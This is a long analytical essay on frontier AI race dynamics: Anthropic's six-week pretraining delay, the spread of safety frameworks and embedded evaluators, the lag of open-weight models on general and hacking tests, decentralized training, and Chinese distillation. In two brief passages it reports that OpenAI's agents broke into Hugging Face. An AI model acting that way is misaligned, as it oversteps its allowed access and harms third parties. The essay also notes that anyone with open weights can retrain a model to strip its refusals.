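Anthropic's announcement of 30 November comes closer to that case, because no incident prompted it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January for its next generation of models. Anthropic plans to use the six weeks or more to protect the new model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior fits human intentions. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress.

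Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, including several of the people who led its capability research. It has paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause will last until its classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse, have improved.

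Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models, although safety work can begin at once. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait about four to six times as long. According to Diario TI, he presents Anthropic's steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are so closely matched. If the nearest rival is three months behind, the delay halves the lead. But Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* notes that smaller-scale research will continue. The company should therefore lose less than six weeks of progress on capabilities.

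The delay is also small compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Associated Press, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI). At that speed, even if Anthropic halted completely for six weeks, it would make as much progress in a year as it would have made in about 21 months at its 2025 pace. The delay does give Anthropic's safety teams some extra time.

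WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the decision, less than two weeks after they began trading. One day's price movement cannot show that investors approved of the delay, but it does not support the claim that markets force a company to keep racing.

It is not yet clear how rivals will respond. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan commentary, points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Alibaba, a Chinese rival, also released Qwen4 Max that month. But Anthropic announced its delay only on 30 November, so none of these releases was a response to the announcement. Constantin reported that on 29 November Google DeepMind credited AI-assisted self-improvement for Gemini's recent gains. That makes Google less likely to adopt a waiting period on its own.

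Irving's proposed trial halt depends on rivals noticing it and having time to respond. Anthropic has now made its delay public, and in January it will decide whether to extend the delay after seeing what others do.

### Does good practice spread?

One company's restraint has more value if it also influences rivals. In what Amodei calls a race to the top, careful practices spread through customers, publicity, published safety techniques and hiring. He admits that a leading company has more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

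Mowshowitz makes this tension his main objection. He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to build more powerful AI as well as a race to be careful, and he considers even Anthropic's standard of care far too low. He also doubts the evidence from hiring. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its values, so other companies may overestimate how much those values matter to recruits.

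Safety frameworks are the best example in Amodei's favor. OpenAI (2023) published its first Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic says its policy encouraged both, and that some companies later added classifiers against biological weapons similar to its own. The order of events fits this account but does not prove it. In its framework, OpenAI refers instead to its own experience of releasing models gradually, and all three companies were responding to rapid progress in AI.

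Anthropic says the principles behind the voluntary frameworks also helped shape the law. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the rules in California and Europe. A company can no longer simply abandon its framework where these laws apply.

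But the promises in these frameworks did not last as well as the practice of publishing them. OpenAI added its clause about careless rivals in 2025, and Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause ten months later. This supports the suspicion that companies copy what takes little effort or sacrifice. The classifiers are a partial exception, because some rivals adopted them even though they take work to build and can block legitimate requests.

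In September 2026, Amodei promised embedded evaluators for Anthropic, which provides a more recent test. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Publicity explains this better than pressure from job candidates, who would not have had time to spread the idea by turning OpenAI down. Amodei had made his promise in a widely read essay while OpenAI was still under scrutiny for the Hugging Face break-in. One company's public pledge can evidently lead a direct rival to match it, at least when refusing would look bad.

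Getting companies to keep the promise in full is harder. Mowshowitz welcomes the access evaluators have received but says it falls short of what employees have, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. For example, METR's researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic, and the public learned from their review that the company's pace had roughly doubled. But Anthropic withheld much of the supporting evidence for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI.

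Evaluators can help rivals trust each other by exposing a secret burst of research, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, but only if the company shows them the relevant work and cannot stop them from reporting what they find.

### If someone else will do it

*It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, examines the excuse that if one person refuses to do something harmful, someone else will do it. One example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because someone else would otherwise take it. Glover distinguishes this from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Against the second excuse, he imagines 100 bandits who each take one bean from each of 100 villagers' bowls. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. Glover concludes that each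 bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm.

The scientist's excuse is harder to reject on consequences alone, because refusing the job does not reduce the harm if a replacement would do exactly the same work. Glover answers that the outcomes are seldom exactly the same, because a refusal also has side effects, such as its influence on other people.

Derek Parfit offered a different answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each shooter can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit argues that both still act wrongly, because their acts together kill him. By the same reasoning, an AI company could share the blame for a catastrophe that the companies caused together, even if withdrawing would not have prevented it.

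Unlike Parfit's gunmen, Anthropic defends its participation by claiming that it makes the outcome better, because without careful developers the careless ones would set the pace. If that is true, leaving the race could do harm. But the claim depends on whether Anthropic's safety work and influence outweigh its part in speeding up the race.

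## How far do openly released models weaken restraint?

A company that withholds a powerful model doesn't control what other developers release. Some of them publish open models, whose weights anyone can download, that match what the leading companies were selling a few months earlier. If the leaders hold back a dangerous ability, their restraint protects against misuse only until an open developer catches up. After that, anyone can obtain the ability without the leaders' safeguards.

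### What a developer gives up by publishing

A company that sells access to a model runs it on its own computers, so it can watch for misuse, ban a customer, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this for copies that other people run. This loss of control is permanent, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in July 2026.

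Websites that host models can delete them, which stops many casual users. But anyone who has already downloaded a model can keep it and pass it on, as the *International AI Safety Report* notes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people install it.

Developers train most models to refuse certain requests, but anyone with the weights can retrain a model, which can remove the refusals. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the model seemed to resist manipulation better than the other Chinese open models CAISI had tested. But CAISI warned that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can also weaken safeguards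 by accident while adapting a model to a harmless task. It adds that license terms offer little protection. For example, Meta's license prohibited military use, but its models allegedly ended up in Chinese military work.

Open releases may also loosen the leading companies' own promises. OpenAI has a clause that lets it relax its commitments if a rival is careless. A dangerous open model could trigger that clause because users can remove the model's safeguards, but OpenAI would first have to decide that the model's developer counted as a leading one.

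### How far open models trail

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses its Capabilities Index to measure how far open models lag behind the best models of any kind. For each day, it finds the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The lag is the time since that date. Epoch AI reported an average lag of about three months for January 2023 to October 2025, and of four months for January to May 2026.

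This test is lenient because the older model only has to be "not clearly better." Since the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. For example, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 points in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. A model that trails this narrowly can pass the lenient test but not the stricter one.

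The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. It averaged 8 points in 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gain 14 points a year, so they take about seven months to gain 8.

AISI tested models' hacking ability with 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, and with whole attacks on simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, but on the 32-step attack it got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

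Others have measured the lag differently. CAISI used its own set of tests, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index. The newest figures, from September and October 2026, are in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings.

| Source | Ability tested | Open model or period | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
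| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| yaroslavvb | General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Visual reasoning | September 2026 | About 7 months |
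| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

A prominent estimate from Bengio and colleagues is much longer than Epoch's three months. They put the lag of openly released models at "less than one year" in their text and about one year in a chart caption, although the chart uses Epoch's scores from 2025. Epoch's figure deserves more weight because Epoch explains how it calculated it.

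It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI found that open models released between January and September 2025 trailed by 6 to 10 months in hacking, so by its measure the gap had narrowed by mid-2026. But Epoch's figure for the overall gap rose slightly, and its latest hacking figure is at the upper end of AISI's range.

### Why the real gap may be larger or smaller

Epoch gives two reasons why its figures may be too low. First, open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Second, the leading companies do not release all their strongest models, and Epoch can score only models with enough public results.

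How Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, compares with its rivals depends on the test. Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws. This was higher than the scores for Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But on Epoch's hacking index, GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind.

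The gap between open and closed models can also be wide on the hardest tasks. In July, the American and British institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved exploiting real software flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, making the target computer run any code the attacker chooses, while the strongest closed models averaged 20 successes with their safeguards switched off.

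Other evidence suggests that the published figures exaggerate the lag. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models it tested, so it probably underestimates them slightly. A published model can also improve after release. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and owes every gain to further training, according to its model card. About two months after GLM-5.2 came out, GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting flaws. Other groups with a model's weights can also train it further, though few have Z.ai's staff and computing power.

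A long lag also offers little protection if the trailing model is already dangerous. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could use published security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

### The price of a fixed capability

Open models are often cheaper to use, which increases the number of people who can afford a given ability. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

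- Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, released four months later.
- Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later.

The price of the same work therefore fell by a factor of about 2.5 in the first case and about 45 in the second. In an older comparison on Epoch's list, from January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 rivaled OpenAI's o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost. These comparisons are too few, and their results too different, to give a single reliable rate at which prices fall.

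Companies charge for AI models by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. AISI estimated that a hacking test using 100 million tokens would cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Opus 4.5 therefore costs about 71 times as much as DeepSeek's model for the same number of tokens. But DeepSeek's model did worse on the long simulated attack than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model released seven months before it, so the lower price did not buy the same capability. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, and the real cost of running the open models may differ.

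Releasing a model openly pushes down the price of using it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer an open model to customers, and that competition among these companies drives the price toward the cost of computing. This competition would continue even if the leading developers stopped training new models.

The strongest open models still need far more computing power than a home computer has. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. If that still holds, an ability spreads first to anyone who can rent servers and some months later to people with a good home computer, who can use it without a hosting company seeing what they do.

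### If the leaders stopped today

Suppose that all the companies with leading closed models stop improving them today, and that open developers, who are four months behind, keep their current pace. Suppose also that without the pause, the leaders would have released a new level of capability in three months.

| | Leaders continue | Leaders stop |
|---|---|---|
| Today's best capability becomes public | Month 4 | Month 4 |
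| The next level first appears | Month 3, in a closed model | Month 7, in an open model |
| The next level becomes public | Month 7 | Month 7 |

The halt delays the first appearance of the next level of capability by four months. This helps if the main danger is that someone will lose control of a more capable system. But criminals who download open models would get that level on the same day as they would have without the halt.

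Restraint could even leave defenders worse off. AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to fix weaknesses, using the best closed models, before attackers get similar models without safeguards. In the example, the next level of capability appears first in an open model, so defenders get no early access to it. A company that kept developing but gave its new model only to trusted defenders would preserve that advantage, but the next level would also exist sooner.

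The example depends on open developers keeping their pace without the leaders, but the lag was measured while the leaders were also advancing. Followers can copy ideas that have already worked, and some learn directly from the leaders' models through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). If open developers moved at only half their present speed on their own, today's best capability would become public after eight months and the next level after 14, so restraint by the leaders would delay misuse too.

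The four months run from a closed model's release, but companies finish models before they release them. If the leaders stopped with a model they had completed but not yet released, open developers would need longer than four months to match it.

### Why developers publish weights, and why some stop

Releasing a model openly helps a newcomer enter the market, because a company with little reputation and few data centers abroad can reach customers through other firms' servers. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank that favors free markets, argues that Chinese open models succeed largely on price. Another commercial motive, according to Özcan and colleagues, is that giving away one product can increase demand for others. Some developers also believe in open science, or expect outsiders to find safety problems that internal testing would miss.

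Governments have their own reasons to support openness. France wants AI that does not depend on foreign companies, and the French developer Mistral presents its open models as a way to get it. The Manhattan Institute says China's position in open models rests partly on state subsidies and other government policies. The institute wants American companies to publish more so that developers around the world build on American technology instead.

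The leading American companies keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation and partly for safety. In 2025, OpenAI delayed an open model, its first since 2019, because of safety concerns, then published it that August. Many developers now publish some models and keep others private. Google publishes its Gemma models but not Gemini. Meta published the weights of Llama 4 in 2025, but Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through the company's own service.

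The supply of strong open models depends on decisions that companies and governments can reverse. The best ones in 2026 came from a few Chinese developers, chiefly Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that the Chinese government might restrict open releases to protect its strategic interests. If these developers kept their next models private, open models could quickly fall further behind closed ones, even if the developers' research did not slow down.

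### Benefits and risks of openness

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Open weights let groups without that much money study such a model and adapt it, for example to a language that large companies neglect. Users can keep sensitive data on their own computers, and no supplier can change or withdraw a model they rely on. AISI uses open weights in some of its own safety research.

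Open release also lets more people look for flaws, which Bengio and colleagues think makes discovery more likely but not certain. Even when someone finds a flaw, the developer cannot repair every copy. Attackers can also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

Another argument for openness concerns power. In *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, the libertarian Cato Institute warns that limits on open models could make it easier for a government to interfere with access to information, and it considers such limits more dangerous than the models themselves. The concern grows if a few companies agree on what everyone else may use. But publishing weights lets people use an existing model without giving them the computing power to train the next one, so the leading companies would keep much of their power.

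The dispute is sharpest over computer security. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2, an openly released model, because the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests, Axios reported. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can then fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, calls this overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week but a hospital cannot.

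Both sides have evidence. Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, which helps defenders if the software's owners fix them. But the Firefox result supports Papadatos, since the attacks worked after a fix was published but before it reached users' computers. The Hugging Face case shows that defenders need capable models that will help them, but a developer of closed models could meet that need by giving verified defenders fuller access.

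Some regulators and researchers judge an open release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing models and other technologies. This avoids blaming a new model for what people could already do. However, Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one, like the thefts in Glover's example of the bandits.

### Testing and staged release

Developers can release a model in stages, giving it to progressively larger groups and looking for problems before publishing the weights, which cannot be undone. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026, it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over the model after publication.

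Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, but wrote on the model card that the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". A developer that can misjudge the result of its own training needs time to test a model before publishing it. Two weeks may be enough to discover a serious problem, but it is probably too short for the owners of vulnerable software to fix everything the model can find.

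Tests also have to allow for changes users will make. Before OpenAI published its open models in 2025, it deliberately trained versions of them for harmful purposes and reported that even these did not reach its High danger level. This is a better test than checking whether the original model refuses bad requests. But it covers only the training methods OpenAI tried, and outsiders may later find more effective ones.

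Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which models trained this way resisted harmful retraining ten times better than models with defenses added afterward, although the filtering may weaken useful abilities.

Özcan and colleagues propose two kinds of limited access for models too dangerous to publish. Approved researchers could download the weights under strict security rules, much as medical databases share patient records. Others could work with the model in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. Both would keep some of the research benefits, but a single leak of the weights would have the same effect as publication.

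The Manhattan Institute suggests that the leading companies publish capable open versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. In return, the companies would receive legal protection to cooperate on security. A schedule would give defenders time to prepare, as long as a failed evaluation could still stop a release.

The US government drew up a voluntary review of advanced models in August 2026. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models would be exempt. Hess (2026) specified in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the exemption covered those made by American companies. The review therefore leaves out the releases that a developer cannot take back if testing has missed something. Axios reported later that month that the Trump administration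 seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models.

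## Can powerful models be trained outside the large data centres?

Anyone can adapt an open model, but so far only companies with access to very large data centers have trained frontier models. If thousands of people could train one by pooling smaller computers over the internet, a halt by the largest companies would achieve less. Training models this way works, but the largest such runs have used about a thousandth as much compute as a frontier run.

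### Why the chips sit together

Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, in small steps. At each step, every chip processes its own batch of text and calculates how the parameters should change for the model to predict that text better. The chips then average their results and all make the same change, so their copies of the model stay identical. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

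Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters of 2 bytes each. One full set of changes to them is then 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits, and takes 160 seconds to send over a 1 gigabit per second connection. If the calculation for each step takes 10 seconds, the chips are idle 94% of the time.

Data centers connect their chips with very fast links. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give typical speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second between chips in one machine and tens of gigabytes per second between machines. Home uploads run at about 60 megabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At that speed, standard training of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years.

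Because the chips wait for each other at each step, one broken chip also stops the rest. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A data center can bring in a spare chip and restart from a saved copy. On a network of privately owned computers, people join and leave without warning, so a training run that restarted each time would make little progress.

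### Training with fewer exchanges

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, reduced the number of exchanges. Most later systems build on their method, which works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains alone for several hundred steps.
3. The sites compare their new parameters with the old ones and average the differences.
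4. A second procedure applies this average to the shared model, and every site continues from the result.

If θ is the shared model, k the number of sites and θᵢ the model at site i after training alone, the averaged difference is:

Δ = (1/k) Σ (θ − θᵢ)

Subtracting Δ from θ would give the average of the sites' models. Douillard and colleagues got better results by adding momentum, which carries part of the change from previous rounds into the next one.

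With 500 steps between exchanges, the 10-billion-parameter model trains for 5,000 seconds and then takes 160 seconds to send its changes. Communication now adds about 3% to the training time.

Douillard and colleagues tested the method with eight sites and a model of 150 million parameters. The model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for standard training with the same data and compute. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. But their largest model had 400 million parameters, so they could not tell whether the method would work for models hundreds of times larger.

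Other researchers have since made each exchange smaller. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, sent only the largest one in every 64 changes and saved the rest for later rounds. Each change they sent took 14 bits, including its position. This would cut the 160 gigabits in the example above to about 2.2 gigabits, which a home connection could upload in roughly 36 seconds.

DiLoCo still requires every site to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers. Avraham and colleagues instead divided the model's layers among the participants and compressed the signals passed between them about a hundredfold. A gaming graphics card can then help train a model too large for its memory.

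These savings reduce quality somewhat. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to reach the same result. Nobody has tested the method on that scale.

### What people have trained over the internet

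A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The table compares four internet training runs with Meta's conventionally trained Llama 2 70B, using this estimate. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | Compute (FLOP) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
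| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 sites at once | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% on MMLU |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved contributors | 3 × 10²³ | 24.2% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70, about 17 at once | 5 × 10²³ | 67.1% on MMLU |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 computers | 3 × 10²² | Close to a comparison run in a data center |
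| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Meta alone | 8 × 10²³ | 65.6% on MMLU |

Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that training over the internet can produce a good model for the compute it uses. It did slightly better on MMLU than Llama 2 70B with little more than half the compute, though it did worse on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the two models learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training over the internet. Covenant's makers also had almost three more years of research to draw on. Covenant only matches a 2023 model, so in 2026 it is far behind the open models from Moonshot and Z.ai.

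Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to supply at least eight B200 chips, which Nvidia makes for data centers, and a blockchain system rewarded participants for useful work. The sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results.

Pluralis-8B comes closer to the popular idea of volunteers pooling home computers. Most of its 330 contributors used consumer graphics cards. Over 40 days, computers joined the run 669 times and left it 607 times, and training continued throughout. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a data centre would have. But at the same pace, the network would need more than 2,000 years to match the compute of Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI lists (about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP).

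The blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) makes a larger claim. It says that it and China Mobile trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025 over connections of 1 gigabit per second. The number of parameters alone does not show how much training a model received or how good it is. The company began retraining the model publicly in March 2026 and promised to release the weights and test results, which would let others check.

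Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used the internet differently for INTELLECT-2, improving an existing open model, QwQ-32B, with reinforcement learning. More than 800 computers wrote answers to problems, while a smaller group used the scored answers to update the model. This kind of work tolerates slow connections better because a computer can keep writing answers with a version of the model that is a few steps old. Prime Intellect went back to a central cluster for the larger INTELLECT-3.

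### How quickly the gap could close

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier runs. The compute used in internet runs had grown by a factor of about 20 a year since 2020, compared with about 5 for frontier runs. If both rates continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

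The two best-documented large runs suggest slower growth. The reports on INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B came out 15 months apart, and the second model used about eight times as much compute as the first. At a growth rate of 20 times a year, it would have used more than 40 times as much. Frontier runs would also grow about eightfold over the same period, so internet training may have only kept pace with them. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason not to rely on the 2031 date. Frontier companies also rarely disclose how much compute they use, and their 2026 models may have needed considerably more than Grok 4.

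Growth also depends on persuading enough people to contribute. Epoch AI looked at two earlier networks to see how large one might become:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins for medical research, was the largest volunteer computing project ever. At its peak it could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar to the compute behind the original GPT-4.
- Bitcoin's network contains equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data center that uses about a gigawatt of power and could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times as much as Grok 4.

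Bitcoin reached that size because its participants earn money directly from their equipment. A training network would need a comparable reward, but a half-trained model brings in no revenue. Epoch thinks today's training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

*You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article in Fair Observer, claims that training over the internet has overcome every major objection, including cost and scale. The 2026 runs show that it can work, but they do not overcome the objection about scale. The article also describes the Pluralis run as using thousands of chips, whereas Avraham and colleagues count 330 contributing computers.

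Public projects can also get large amounts of compute through donations. In September 2026, the Marin project began training an open model with 535 billion parameters on donated computing power, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The run depends on a single donor, the foundation of Jensen Huang and his wife Lori, whose fortune comes from Nvidia, the chipmaker he runs. The model uses only 23 billion of its parameters for each token, so training it on the planned 18 trillion tokens requires about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about five times what Covenant-72B used and about 1/200 of what Grok 4 used.

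### Who has the computing power

Renting the chips for a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost roughly $460 million. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, and Epoch assumes that training uses about 30% of that capacity. At that rate, the run would take about 230 million chip-hours, at an assumed rent of $2 each. The estimate excludes staff, data, experiments and failed attempts. A developer would also have to find a supplier with enough chips to rent out.

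Few companies have large data centres. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of the world's total. Epoch AI also found that Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei design the vast majority of AI chips. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue.

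Companies that train AI models often rent the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Together with xAI, they probably had access to fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. The rest ran other companies' AI models, selected advertisements and served cloud customers, among other things. If OpenAI or Anthropic stopped training, the owners of the chips could rent them to a rival once the contracts allowed it.

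The supply of chips is growing fast, but much of the growth goes to the same companies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the doubling time of new AI computing capacity at nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s. By comparison, Covenant averaged 17 participants with eight B200s each, for a total of fewer than 140 chips.

### One owner, many sites

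"Decentralized training" can mean two things. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that spread a training run across their own data centers from communities that train over the internet. The chips are far apart in both cases, but control passes to more people only in the second.

Large companies already train models on more than one cluster of chips, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Electricity is a major reason, because few places can supply several gigawatts to a single site. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch describes how a company could divide a 10-gigawatt run among a dozen sites across thousands of kilometers. Epoch expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first, since a single site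 is simpler to run.

Google has also adapted DiLoCo for its own use. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each group of chips continues without waiting for the others, while a central program merges their changes as they arrive. In a simulated run on 1.2 million chips, each chip failed about once a year, so there was a failure about every 26 seconds. Standard training spent 58% of its time on useful work, compared with 88% for the new method. Models of up to 9 billion parameters scored about the same with either method. In a separate test, Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

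These are small models by Google's standards, but a company like Google that wants to train larger ones already owns the chips and data centers. It can lay fast cables between sites and does not have to recruit or pay strangers. A volunteer network using the same software still has to find the computing power. Distributed training therefore helps the largest companies at least as much as it helps their smaller competitors.

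Frontier training is now spread across locations, but a few companies still control it. If they all stopped, volunteers could not, for now, train the next frontier model. Volunteers could do more by building on open models that a large company has already paid to train, as Prime Intellect did with QwQ-32B. They may also produce better models of their own without catching up in compute, because improved methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. For that reason, Epoch AI expects that models trained over the internet will not fall very far behind the frontier in ability, even if they never match it in scale.

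## If the leading companies slowed down, would the others overtake them?

If the leading American companies all slowed down, the rivals most likely to pass them would be Chinese. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's view that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects will pull ahead. His view assumes that Chinese companies would keep their present speed. ChinaTalk disputed this in December 2026, arguing that much of China's progress depends on American progress and would slow with it.

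### How followers gain from leaders

ChinaTalk calls this dependence "drafting," a term from cycling. A cyclist riding close behind another can keep up with less effort because there is less wind resistance. In AI, the term covers all the ways a follower gains from a leader's earlier work.

The best-known way for a follower to learn from a leader is distillation, which means training on the leader's finished answers. This saves much of the cost of reinforcement learning, because the follower skips most of the failed attempts behind those answers. According to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now spend more than half their compute on techniques such as reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

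DeepSeek, for example, trained a small model on 800,000 examples generated by its own strongest model. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) achieved strong results in mathematics with only tens of thousands of examples from OpenAI's o1. Matching a frontier model across many kinds of work takes far more data, and it also takes compute. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that the gain depends partly on how much compute the follower has for training.

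Followers also draft in other ways:

- They can adopt methods that leaders have already proven, which they learn about from publications, conversations or returning employees.
- They can buy training material later at a lower price. Leaders pay a premium for new datasets and reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks for models), which suppliers often sell more widely and cheaply some months later.
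- They can steal research secrets or a model's weights.

### How large the gap is

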